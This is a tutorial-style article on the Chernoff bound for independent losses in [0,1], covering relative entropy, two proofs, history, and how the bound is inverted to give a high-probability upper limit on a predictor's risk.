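# The Chernoff bound for averages of variables in [0,1] and its use in bounding risk

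## Risk, samples and what a high-probability bound promises

The Chernoff bound limits the probability that the average of independent random quantities lands far from its expected value, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of quantities grows. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, traces the version for coin flips to a 1952 paper by Herman Chernoff and credits Wassily Hoeffding (1963) with the same statement for quantities anywhere between 0 and 1. Machine learning mostly uses the bound in reverse, to work out from an observed average how large the expected value could be.

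Suppose a company tests a finished spam filter on 1,000 labelled messages that played no part in building it, and the filter gets 50 wrong. The obvious estimate of its long-run error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. A filter with a true error rate of 6% would make 50 or fewer mistakes on about one such sample in ten, so 6% is still plausible. A filter with a true error rate of 10% would do that well on fewer than one sample in a million. The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit of about 6.9% if the company accepts a 5% chance that a random sample will produce a limit below the true rate.

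### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A loss is a number in [0,1] that scores one prediction on one data point, where 0 is the best score. The spam filter has a binary loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Other losses, such as squared error, can also take values in between. If a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

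Losses on another scale can often be brought into [0,1] by dividing them by their maximum. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. Dividing by 3,000,000 turns these into losses of 1 and about 0.0007. This method doesn't work for losses with no known maximum, such as the squared error on house prices.

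The risk, written p, is the expected loss of a fixed predictor on a new data point. For a binary loss it is simply the probability of a mistake. The empirical risk, written X̄, is the average of the losses X₁, …, Xₙ on the n points of a sample. The company can compute X̄, which is 0.05 for the spam filter. It cannot compute p, because p depends on the whole distribution of messages the filter will ever meet. (Names vary. Langford calls the risk the "true error" and uses "empirical error" for the number of mistakes rather than their average.)

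The observed and true error rates can differ substantially on a small sample. Langford's example is a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and errs on 38 days out of 100, while its unknown true error rate might be 0.5. A fair coin gives 38 or fewer heads in 100 flips about 1% of the time, so this result would be unlikely but possible.

If the predictor is fixed and the data points are independent draws from one distribution, each binary loss is a flip of a coin whose bias p is the risk, so estimating the risk means estimating the bias of the coin. A graded loss, such as 0.09, doesn't correspond to a coin flip. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022) prove in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables in the Unit Interval* that the same upper limit on the risk holds for graded losses, and remark that this version of the bound is less well known.

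### Held-out data and independence

These definitions depend on the predictor being fixed. A held-out sample is data that played no part in choosing the predictor. Seldin illustrates the problem with reusing training data through the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point. The rule has zero error on its own training data because each training point is closest to itself, so this error cannot be used to estimate its risk. With held-out data, one could replace any point in the sample with a fresh one and still have the same predictor.

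Test data is held out only if it was not used to choose what it is testing. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents repeatedly revised a training script to improve a score. For the classification tasks, the experimenters randomly split the usual evaluation data into two halves. The agents received scores from one half, while the other half never entered any agent's workspace. Only the second half counts as held out for an agent's final script, because scores on the first half helped to pick that script.

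The losses must also be independent, which means that once the predictor and the distribution are given, knowing the loss on one point doesn't help predict the loss on another. Langford calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in this theory, and admits that his rain example satisfies it only roughly, and only for well-separated days. A thousand spam messages from a single mass mailing would be closer to one data point than to a thousand.

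### What "with probability at least 1−δ" covers

A risk bound is a procedure. It takes a sample and returns an upper limit, which we may call U. The error probability δ is the largest allowed probability that U falls below the true risk, and the guarantee reads

P(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ, whatever the value of p.

Statisticians call the probability on the left the coverage of the procedure. The risk p is an unknown constant, so the only random quantity is the limit U, which varies with the sample. Another 1,000 messages might have produced 43 mistakes, or 58, and each count would give a different limit. With δ = 0.05, in the long run at most one sample in twenty yields a limit below p.

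This way of thinking comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937. He recommended drawing the sample, computing the limits, and stating that the unknown quantity lies within them. Someone who always follows these steps at the 99% level will be right in about 99% of cases, even if each case is a different problem with its own unknown constant. So a company that bounds the risk of a spam filter today and of a fraud detector tomorrow can count both towards one error rate.

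Observing 50 mistakes does not mean there is a 95% probability that the filter's risk is below 0.069. Neyman asked whether the stated probability still applies once the sample is drawn and the limits computed, and replied, "The answer is obviously in the negative." By then the limit and the risk are both fixed numbers, and the risk either exceeds the limit or does not. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call applying the probability to a computed limit the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy".

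Coverage is a property of a procedure on average over samples, and the sample in hand may show that this is one of the times the bound fails. Suppose a procedure rolls a twenty-sided die, reports that the risk is at most 0 if the die shows a one, and otherwise reports that it is at most 1. This procedure covers the true risk at least 95% of the time, for every predictor, without using any data. But someone who has just rolled a one, and so reports that a spam filter never errs, has no reason to be 95% confident in that report.

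The Chernoff bound is a far more sensible procedure than the die, but its coverage is still not a degree of belief about the risk. If a predictor makes no mistakes on 20 held-out points, the bound gives an upper limit of about 0.14 at δ = 0.05. For simplicity, assume the risk can only be 0.01 or 0.20. A flawless sample then has probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 in the first case and 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.012 in the second. If the two risks were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1.4% that the risk is 0.20 and the limit therefore wrong. If 99 out of 100 predictors from this source have a risk of 0.20, that probability rises to 58%. The guarantee holds under both assumptions, because a predictor with risk 0.20 produces a flawless sample, the only kind that makes the bound fail for it, just 1.2% of the time. The bound doesn't use information about how common bad predictors were to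 begin with, but a statement of belief about p needs it, in the form of a prior distribution.

Not everyone accepts Neyman's refusal to attach a probability to the single case. In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) treats "the interval covers" as an event to be forecast. Under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the constant forecast with the best expected score is the coverage probability, and "it covers", read as a forecast of 100%, does worse. Lee also allows the forecast to change when some feature of the data is informative about coverage, so in the die example nobody should forecast 95% after a one. The companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026), makes an analogy with medicine. A patient with a positive flu test either has flu or does not, but the doctor properly works with a probability of 81%.

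The forecasting argument seems right, but it supports a weaker forecast for the Chernoff bound than for Lee's intervals. Lee's intervals have coverage exactly equal to the stated level, while the Chernoff bound has coverage of *at least* 1 − δ, by a margin that depends on the unknown p, so the theory gives only a lower bound for the forecast. The flu analogy also assumes prior information, the 10% prevalence of flu among patients, which is combined with the accuracy of the test to get the 81%. The example of the 20 points had no such information.

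By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If an upper limit and a lower limit each fail with probability at most δ/2, then both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the two failures are independent.

### Relative entropy between two coins

To say how surprising an empirical risk of 0.05 would be if the true risk were 0.10, the Chernoff bound needs a measure of how far apart two coins are. The measure is the binary relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

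kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. In what follows q is usually the observed average and p a candidate for the true risk.

Suppose a fraction q of n coin flips came up heads. The probability of that exact sequence under a coin with bias q, divided by its probability under a coin with bias p, is exp(n kl(q, p)). For the spam filter, kl(0.05, 0.10) is about 0.0167, so the observed sequence of 1,000 results is exp(16.7), or roughly 18 million, times as probable under a risk of 0.05 as under a risk of 0.10. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) equivalently interprets relative entropy as the expected loss of efficiency in data compression from encoding one distribution with a code designed for the other. For the 1,000 results, that loss is about 24 extra bits.

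| q | p | kl(q, p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0167 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0207 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0513 |
| 0.05 | 0 | infinite |

The gap between q and p is 0.05 in every row, but the divergence ranges from 0.005 to infinity. It is infinite in the last row because a coin with zero probability of heads cannot produce even one head. Likewise, a single mistake rules out a risk of zero.

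If q = p, both logarithms vanish and kl is 0; otherwise it is positive. For fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of kl with respect to q is ln(q/p) − ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero at q = p. The second derivative is 1/q + 1/(1 − q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which is always positive, so the curve bends upwards throughout and touches zero only at q = p. For fixed q, the derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so kl(q, p) increases as the candidate risk p rises above the observed average q.

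The second derivative also explains the spread in the table. Kakade points out in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* that it equals one over the variance of the coin. Its smallest value is 4, at q = 1/2, and it rises to about 21 at q = 0.05 and 101 at q = 0.01. On 1,000 points, the error rate of a predictor with risk 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.016, compared with 0.007 for a predictor with risk 0.05. A gap of 0.05 is therefore much less likely for the second predictor, and good predictors have risk near zero.

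The second and third rows of the table show that swapping the arguments of kl changes its value, so kl is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that, for two coins with biases of at least 1/2, the divergence is smaller when the coin nearer to fair is the second argument. Exchanging heads and tails gives the same rule for biases below 1/2. This is the relevant range for an upper limit on a small risk, where q is the low observed average and p is the higher candidate value. The same source gives (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) as an upper bound on the divergence. For q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, this bound is 0.028, while the divergence is 0.0167.

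### Markov's inequality and the expected exponential

The proof of the Chernoff bound rests on a much cruder fact. Markov's inequality states that for any random quantity Z that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a.

The quantity that is 1 when Z ≥ a and 0 otherwise never exceeds Z/a, so its expectation, P(Z ≥ a), never exceeds E[Z]/a. The two sides are equal when Z only takes the values 0 and a, so improving the inequality requires knowing more about Z.

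Markov's inequality is weak when applied directly to averages. Seldin applies it to ten flips of a fair coin and finds that the probability of eight or more heads is at most 5/8; the exact value is about 0.055. More data does not tighten the bound. If the risk is 0.10, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of an empirical risk of 0.20 or more by one half, whether there are ten data points or ten million.

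The remedy is to apply Markov's inequality to exp(λX), where λ is a real number, because exp(λX) is positive whatever the sign of X or λ. Its mean, the expected exponential E[exp(λX)], is called the moment generating function in textbooks. A positive λ gives most weight to large values of X, and a negative λ gives most weight to small ones. Negative λ matters most for an upper limit on risk, because the danger there is a sample whose losses are too low. If X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected exponential is 1 − p + p exp(λ). For p = 0.10 and λ = −1, it is about 0.937.

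The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. For 1,000 independent flips of the same coin, the expected exponential of the sum is therefore 0.937 to the power 1,000, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. The sample size is now the exponent, whereas it made no difference when Markov's inequality was applied to the average itself.

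## The tail bound and its proof

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent losses in [0,1]. Their expectations p₁, …, pₙ may differ from one another, and p stands for the average of these expectations. The Chernoff tail bound consists of two inequalities, one for each side of p:

P(X̄ ≥ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(q, p)) for p ≤ q ≤ 1 (the upper tail),

P(X̄ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(q, p)) for 0 ≤ q ≤ p (the lower tail).

Both bounds hold for every sample size. If a fixed predictor is tested on n draws from one distribution, every pᵢ equals the risk, and so does p. An upper limit on the risk depends on the lower-tail bound, but the upper-tail bound is slightly easier to prove, and the lower-tail bound then follows in a few lines.

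At the upper end of the range, q = p, the divergence is zero and the bound is 1, which is trivial. At the lower end, q = 0, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), so the bound is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is exactly the probability that a coin with bias p gives no heads in n flips.

### Proof of the upper tail

The proof here follows *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*. Assume that 0 < p < q < 1, write S for the sum X₁ + … + Xₙ, and take any λ > 0. The exponential function is increasing, so X̄ is at least q exactly when exp(λS) is at least exp(λnq). Markov's inequality then gives

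P(X̄ ≥ q) ≤ E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnq).

Because the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product:

E[exp(λS)] = E[exp(λX₁)] × … × E[exp(λXₙ)].

Only this step uses independence. If the sample were 1,000 copies of one message, S would equal 1000·X₁, and E[exp(1000λX₁)] can be far larger than the thousandth power of E[exp(λX₁)].

For a coin flip with bias pᵢ, the factor E[exp(λXᵢ)] equals 1 − pᵢ + pᵢ exp(λ). A graded loss could have any distribution on [0,1], so its factor is unknown, but there is a simple limit on how large it can be. As a function of z, exp(λz) is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. Between z = 0 and z = 1 the graph therefore lies on or below the chord, the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

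exp(λz) ≤ 1 − z + z exp(λ) for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

With λ = 1 and z = 0.5, for instance, the left side is 1.65 and the right side is 1.86. The right side is linear in z, so its expectation depends on the distribution of the loss only through the mean. Putting Xᵢ in place of z and taking expectations gives

E[exp(λXᵢ)] ≤ 1 − pᵢ + pᵢ exp(λ).

The n expectations may still differ. The arithmetic–geometric mean inequality states that the product of n non-negative numbers is at most the nth power of their average. The average of the numbers 1 − pᵢ + pᵢ exp(λ) is 1 − p + p exp(λ), so

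P(X̄ ≥ q) ≤ [(1 − p + p exp(λ)) / exp(λq)]ⁿ.

This holds for every positive λ, and the left side does not contain λ, so the best bound comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. The logarithm of the expression in square brackets is

f(λ) = ln(1 − p + p exp(λ)) − λq.

Its derivative is p exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ)) − q, which is zero when

exp(λ) = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)).

Since q is larger than p, this ratio exceeds 1, so λ is positive, as the proof requires. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) calculates the second derivative, which is p(1 − p) exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ))². This is always positive, so the zero of the derivative is a minimum.

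At this λ, the quantity 1 − p + p exp(λ) simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

f(λ) = ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − q ln(q/p) − q ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first and last terms combine into −(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), so the sum is −q ln(q/p) − (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = −kl(q, p). Raising exp(−kl(q, p)) to the power n gives the bound. For q = 1, no finite λ minimizes the expression in square brackets, but the expression approaches p as λ grows, so the bound becomes pⁿ.

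### The lower tail and a worked example

To get the lower tail, apply the result to 1 − X₁, …, 1 − Xₙ. These are also independent and in [0,1], and their expectations average 1 − p. Their own average is at least 1 − q exactly when X̄ is at most q, so the upper tail gives

P(X̄ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(1 − q, 1 − p)).

Exchanging heads and tails only swaps the two terms of the binary relative entropy, so kl(1 − q, 1 − p) = kl(q, p). One could also repeat the proof with a negative λ. The function exp(λz) is still convex, so the chord inequality still holds.

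If the spam filter that made 50 mistakes on 1,000 messages has a true risk of 0.10, the best choice of λ satisfies exp(λ) = (0.05 × 0.90)/(0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.474, so λ ≈ −0.747. For one message, the expected exponential is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.474 ≈ 0.9474. Dividing by exp(λq) = exp(−0.747 × 0.05) ≈ 0.9633 gives about 0.9834, and raising this to the thousandth power gives a bound of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. With λ = −1, the same calculation gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, a valid bound but about four times as large.

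For a binary loss, the exact probability is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 to 50 mistakes, which is about 6.0 × 10⁻⁹. The Chernoff bound is roughly nine times this value. The table compares the two in several cases.

| Event | Chernoff bound | Exact probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes on 20 points, risk 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1 |
| At least 8 heads in 10 flips, bias 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 2.7 |
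| At most 50 mistakes on 1,000 points, risk 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| At most 50 mistakes on 1,000 points, risk 0.10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 |
| At most 2,500 heads in 10,000 flips, bias 0.30 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻²⁹ | 24 |

*Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example with 10,000 flips and puts the probability below 10⁻¹⁸. That is correct, but the relative-entropy form of the bound is smaller by a factor of several hundred million.

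The ratio in the last column grows slowly with the sample size, roughly like the square root of n for fixed p and q, while the probability itself shrinks exponentially. An error of a factor of nine in the probability has only a small effect on a bound on the risk. The probability of seeing 50 or fewer mistakes falls so quickly as the assumed risk rises that a small change in the risk offsets the error.

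### Why a bound for coins covers graded losses

The chord inequality implies that, among all random quantities in [0,1] with a given expectation, a coin flip has the largest expected exponential for every λ. A coin flip takes only the values 0 and 1, where the curve and the chord meet, so the inequality becomes an equality.

We can picture this by rounding each loss at random to 0 or 1. If a weather forecast has a loss of 0.09, we replace it with a coin flip that is 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss stays the same, but the added noise raises the expected exponential from exp(0.09λ) to 0.91 + 0.09 exp(λ). That increase is the gap between the curve and the chord at z = 0.09. After rounding, every loss is a coin flip, and any upper bound on the expected exponential for coin flips also applies to the original losses.

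Kakade reaches the same conclusion by comparing derivatives instead of drawing a chord. At λ = 0 the expected exponential is 1 for every distribution. Its derivative with respect to λ is E[X exp(λX)]. For positive λ and X in [0,1], this is at most E[X exp(λ)] = p exp(λ), which is the derivative for a coin with bias p. Since the two expected exponentials are equal at λ = 0, the coin's is at least as large for every positive λ.

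The comparison with coins holds for expected exponentials but not for tail probabilities. Suppose ten losses always equal 0.10. Their average is at most 0.10 with probability 1, whereas ten flips of a coin with bias 0.10 give at most one head with probability 0.74. The exact binomial probability is therefore too small to bound the tail for losses that can take fractional values. The Chernoff bound, which equals 1 in this example, remains valid because its proof compares the losses with coins before it turns the expected exponential into a probability.

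Treating every loss as a coin flip also makes the bound loose when losses vary little. Once the chord has replaced the curve, the calculation depends on a loss's distribution only through its expectation, so the bound is the same however much the losses vary. For example, if a predictor's loss is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, its risk is 0.10 and the variance of its loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.09 for a coin with bias 0.10. For 1,000 points, the probability that the average loss is at most 0.095 is about 0.0009, while the Chernoff bound on that probability is 0.87.

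If the distribution of the loss were known, one could skip the chord and use the true expected exponential. The lecture notes *Chernoff bounds, and Hoeffding's inequality* set out this general recipe. Let ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λX)]. For identically distributed losses and q above their mean, the upper tail is then at most exp(−n ψ*(q)), where

ψ*(q) = the largest value of λq − ψ(λ) over λ ≥ 0.

For the lower tail, the maximum is over λ ≤ 0. The function ψ* is the convex dual of ψ, and for a coin with bias p it is the binary relative entropy kl(q, p). A larger ψ gives a smaller ψ*. Since a coin has the largest ψ among all variables in [0,1] with mean p, kl(q, p) is the smallest exponent any of them can have. For the losses of 0.05 and 0.15, the exponent at q = 0.095 is 0.0050, while kl(0.095, 0.10) is 0.00014. The ratio is about 36, which is also the ratio of the two variances.

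This method is rarely available when bounding a risk, because the distribution of the loss is usually unknown. Knowing a narrower range for the loss can help almost as much. Gerbessiotis draws the chord over a general interval from a to b, which is equivalent to rescaling the losses so that a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. If the losses in the example are known to lie between 0.05 and 0.15, rescaling turns them into flips of a fair coin, and the event becomes a rescaled average of at most 0.45. The bound is then exp(−1000 × kl(0.45, 0.50)) ≈ 0.007 instead of 0.87. The range must be a known property of the loss. The smallest and largest losses in the sample can't be used as the range, because the sample may not include a rarer, larger loss. Other inequalities, such as Bernstein's, use the variance directly.

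### Unequal expectations

The arithmetic–geometric mean step changes nothing for independent draws from one distribution, because they all have the same expectation. It matters when someone designs the sample so that the expectations differ. Suppose a company takes exactly 500 messages from work accounts and 500 from private accounts, and its filter never errs on work messages but errs on each private message with probability 0.20. The expectations average 0.10, so the bound on the probability of 50 or fewer mistakes is still 5.6 × 10⁻⁸.

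All the mistakes must come from the 500 private messages, and the exact probability of at most 50 mistakes among them is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. This is lower than the 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 messages that each have an error probability of 0.10. Fixing the number of messages of each kind removes the random variation in how many difficult messages end up in the sample. In the proof, equal expectations give the largest product of expected exponentials for a given average, so they are the worst case in the same sense that coins are.

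If the company instead draws 1,000 messages at random from an even mixture of both kinds, each draw has an error probability of 0.10 before anyone knows its kind, so all the expectations are equal. In the designed sample, p is the average error rate over the two kinds in the proportions tested. It equals the risk on future messages only if they arrive in the same proportions.

### A second proof, by comparing likelihoods

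In the first proof, relative entropy appears only at the end, after some calculus. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* also contains a proof for coins in which relative entropy appears immediately. This proof compares the probability of the data under two coins, one with the true bias p and one with bias q.

Take the lower tail, so q < p. Let x be a sequence of n results with k ones, and write P_p(x) and P_q(x) for its probability under each coin. Their ratio is

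P_q(x) / P_p(x) = (q/p)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(n−k).

As before, this ratio equals exp(n kl(q, p)) if k = nq. Every one that changes to a zero makes the ratio larger, because q is the lower bias. So for every sequence with at most nq ones,

P_p(x) ≤ exp(−n kl(q, p)) × P_q(x).

We sum both sides over all sequences with at most nq ones. The left side becomes the lower-tail probability under the true coin. On the right, the probabilities P_q(x) sum to at most 1, because they belong to different outcomes of the same experiment. This gives the Chernoff bound again, without an expected exponential or a λ to optimise.

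Samples with few mistakes are rare under the true coin because they are much more probable under another coin. For the filter, the likelihood ratio of 18 million means that if the risk is 0.10, the probability of 50 or fewer mistakes is at most 1 in 18 million.

The original argument is slightly more general. If every sequence x has a weight w(x) and the weights add up to at most 1, the probability that the data have a weight at least s times their true probability is at most 1/s. In terms of data compression, a code designed for the wrong distribution uses at least b fewer bits than the code for the true one with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. For the filter, b is about 24.1, which gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ again.

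The proof also shows why the bound is nine times too large in the example. The sum of P_q(x) over the tail is about 0.54, the probability that a coin with bias 0.05 produces 50 or fewer heads in 1,000 flips. The proof replaces this sum with 1, which accounts for a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 5 arises because the proof treats every sequence in the tail as if it had exactly 50 mistakes. Removing one mistake multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.1, so for a sequence with 45 mistakes the inequality is too generous by a factor of 42.

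The same comparison limits how far anyone could improve the bound for coins. Suppose nq is a whole number. A coin with bias q can produce n + 1 different numbers of heads, from 0 to n, and nq is the most probable of them, so it has probability at least 1/(n + 1). For sequences with exactly nq heads the likelihood ratio is exactly exp(n kl(q, p)), and therefore

exp(−n kl(q, p))/(n + 1) ≤ P(X̄ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(q, p)).

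Because the factor n + 1 grows far more slowly than the exponential shrinks, no bound of the form exp(−cn) with a constant c larger than kl(q, p) can hold for coins at all sample sizes.

The two proofs are closely related. For coin flips, exp(λS) divided by its expectation is a likelihood ratio between a coin of bias p exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ)) and the true coin, so choosing λ means choosing an alternative coin. The derivative of f in the first proof vanishes exactly when the alternative has bias q. Kakade identifies the exponent in this way, as the relative entropy between the alternative coin and the true one. Graded losses have no pair of known likelihoods to compare, but the first proof still covers them because it uses the chord inequality.

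### Where the bound came from

Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, wanted to compare tests of the same hypotheses by the number of observations each needs to reach the same error probabilities. This required finding the rate at which error probabilities shrink as the sample grows. Chernoff showed that the probability that a sum of n independent observations is at most na behaves roughly like mⁿ, where m is the minimum of the moment generating function of X − a and X is a single observation. For a coin with bias p and a below p, m is exp(−kl(a, p)).

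Chernoff credited the short proof through Markov's inequality to Herman Rubin, a colleague at Stanford. In an interview published as Bather's *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996), he recalled that he had derived the result with much more effort, and that he doubted Rubin's claim of a far easier proof for part of it until Rubin showed him the argument. Chernoff mentioned Rubin's help in a technical report but left it out of the published paper because the lemma seemed too trivial. He later remarked that "many things are only trivial once you know them" and said he regretted the omission.

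The result was not entirely new in 1952. Boppana (2023), in *Chernoff Turns 100*, notes that Sergei Bernstein and Harald Cramér had established similar bounds earlier, and Chernoff told Bather that he had not known Cramér's work at the time. The bound has nevertheless kept Chernoff's name. According to the Stanford Department of Statistics' *Remembering Herman Chernoff (1923–2026)* (2026), it became a standard tool among computer scientists and electrical engineers for keeping the error rates of algorithms acceptably small.

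Theorem 1 of Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) gives the version for losses in [0,1] with unequal expectations. The name "Hoeffding's inequality" usually refers to a weaker, simpler bound, exp(−2nt²), which follows from that theorem. Gerbessiotis notes that authors sometimes use the names Chernoff and Hoeffding for the same bound. Bentkus reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004) that nobody improved on the 1963 inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

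Despite this long history, the version for graded losses was less familiar in machine learning when Foong and colleagues wrote their 2022 note. They take the two tail bounds from the literature and cite *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* for the details. Most of the note is about deriving an upper limit on p from these bounds.

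## Turning the tail bound into an upper bound on the risk

The tail bound takes the risk p as known, but after a test the company knows X̄ and wants to know p. Seldin calls this the "inverse problem". The tail bound applies to a value q chosen before the data are collected. Because X̄ is computed from the data, we can't substitute it for q and treat exp(−n kl(X̄, p)) as a probability.

To get an upper bound on the risk, we test every value it could have. For each candidate p, the tail bound gives a threshold that the average loss would fall below with probability at most δ if the risk were p. This threshold depends on p, n and δ but not on the data. We reject p if the observed average is below its threshold, and the upper bound is the largest remaining candidate.

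Suppose a spam filter makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 held-out messages, so X̄ = 0.02, and take δ = 0.05. If the risk were 0.04, the average loss would fall below 0.0258 on at most 5% of samples. The observed average is below this threshold, so we reject 0.04. For a risk of 0.03 the threshold is 0.0178, so we do not reject 0.03. The threshold equals 0.02 when the risk is about 0.0328, which is the upper bound on the risk.

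The true risk is one of the candidates. The upper limit is too low only if we reject the true risk, and the thresholds ensure that this happens with probability at most δ.

### The upper inverse of kl

The thresholds come from setting the tail bound exp(−n kl(q, p)) equal to δ, which means kl(q, p) = ln(1/δ)/n. Write c for the right-hand side. The upper limit is then a value of the upper inverse of kl, defined as

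kl⁻¹(q | c) = the largest p in [0,1] with kl(q, p) ≤ c.

For q below 1, kl(q, p) rises from zero without limit as p moves up from q towards 1, so it equals a given positive c at exactly one point above q, and that point is the upper inverse. For q = 1, the upper inverse is 1. The Chernoff risk bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ kl⁻¹(X̄ | ln(1/δ)/n).

The upper inverse also increases with q, because a higher observed average is more consistent with any given risk above it. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) relies on this property when nobody can compute the empirical risk exactly. Replacing the empirical risk with an upper bound on it still gives a valid result. For example, suppose the labels of five of the 1,000 messages are lost and the filter made 20 mistakes on the rest. The company can count all five as mistakes, which gives X̄ ≤ 0.025 and an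 upper limit of 0.0390 on the risk.

### A two-sided argument

Foong and colleagues first prove a bound that covers deviations in both directions. Fix the true risk p and let c₂ = ln(2/δ)/n. As q goes from 0 to 1, kl(q, p) falls to zero at q = p and then rises again. Suppose it equals c₂ at a point a below p and at a point b above p. Then kl(X̄, p) exceeds c₂ only if X̄ is below a or above b. The two tail bounds limit the probability of each event to exp(−n c₂) = δ/2. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

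kl(X̄, p) ≤ ln(2/δ)/n.

This implies that p is at most kl⁻¹(X̄ | ln(2/δ)/n), which is the Chernoff risk bound with 2/δ in place of 1/δ. The same inequality gives a lower limit, the smallest p with kl(X̄, p) ≤ ln(2/δ)/n. For the improved spam filter, the two limits are 0.0102 and 0.0345, and they hold together with probability at least 95%.

A company that only wants an upper limit doesn't benefit from the factor of 2. In the two-sided version, half of the error probability covers samples whose average loss X̄ is unusually high. The upper limit can't fail on these samples, because it is never below X̄. At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 23% larger than ln(1/δ), so for the same empirical risk the two-sided version needs 23% more data to reach the same upper limit.

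### The one-sided proof

The remedy is to ignore deviations in the harmless direction. Define

kl₊(q, p) = kl(q, p) if q ≤ p, and 0 if q > p.

Langford uses this one-sided version for coins, and Foong and colleagues use it for losses in [0,1]. With c = ln(1/δ)/n, the upper limit holds exactly when kl₊(X̄, p) ≤ c. If X̄ is above p, kl₊ is zero, and the upper limit holds because the limit is at least X̄. If X̄ is at most p, kl₊ is the ordinary kl. Since kl(X̄, p) increases with p in this range, p is at or below the upper limit exactly when kl(X̄, p) ≤ c.

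The bound therefore fails only if X̄ ≤ p and kl(X̄, p) > c. If p = 1, every loss equals 1 with probability 1, and so does the upper limit. If p < 1, there are two cases, depending on the largest value of kl(q, p) for q between 0 and p, which is kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p).

Suppose first that kl(0, p) ≥ c. Since kl(q, p) falls continuously from kl(0, p) to zero as q goes from 0 to p, it equals c at some point a. Failure then requires X̄ < a, and the lower-tail bound gives

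P(X̄ < a) ≤ exp(−n kl(a, p)) = exp(−nc) = δ.

If kl(0, p) < c, no value of X̄ between 0 and p makes kl(X̄, p) larger than c, so the bound cannot fail. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore correct on every sample, not just 95% of them, for any predictor whose risk is below 0.0030. This is because even a sample with no errors gives an upper limit of 0.0030.

Foong and colleagues skip the second case, and their proof uses the point a without checking that it exists. This omission does not affect the theorem. Lattimore and Szepesvari prove the same result for coins in *Bandit Algorithms* and handle the second case by remarking that the inequality "trivially holds".

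The proof uses only the lower-tail bound from the previous section. It therefore applies to losses that can take any value in [0,1], and to independent losses with unequal expectations if p is the average of those expectations.

A similar argument with the upper tail gives a lower limit that also uses ln(1/δ). Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but the probability that both hold may be smaller. Seldin's statement that kl(X̄, p) < ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ is slightly too strong because it uses the ordinary two-sided kl, and Langford's corollary has nearly the same form. For five tosses of a fair coin and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ)/n is 0.599, but kl(X̄, 0.5) is 0.693 if all five tosses agree. The probability of that is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is more than δ. The upper limit alone fails only if there are no heads, which has probability 0.031. The upper limits that Seldin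 and Langford go on to use are correct.

### Committing before the test

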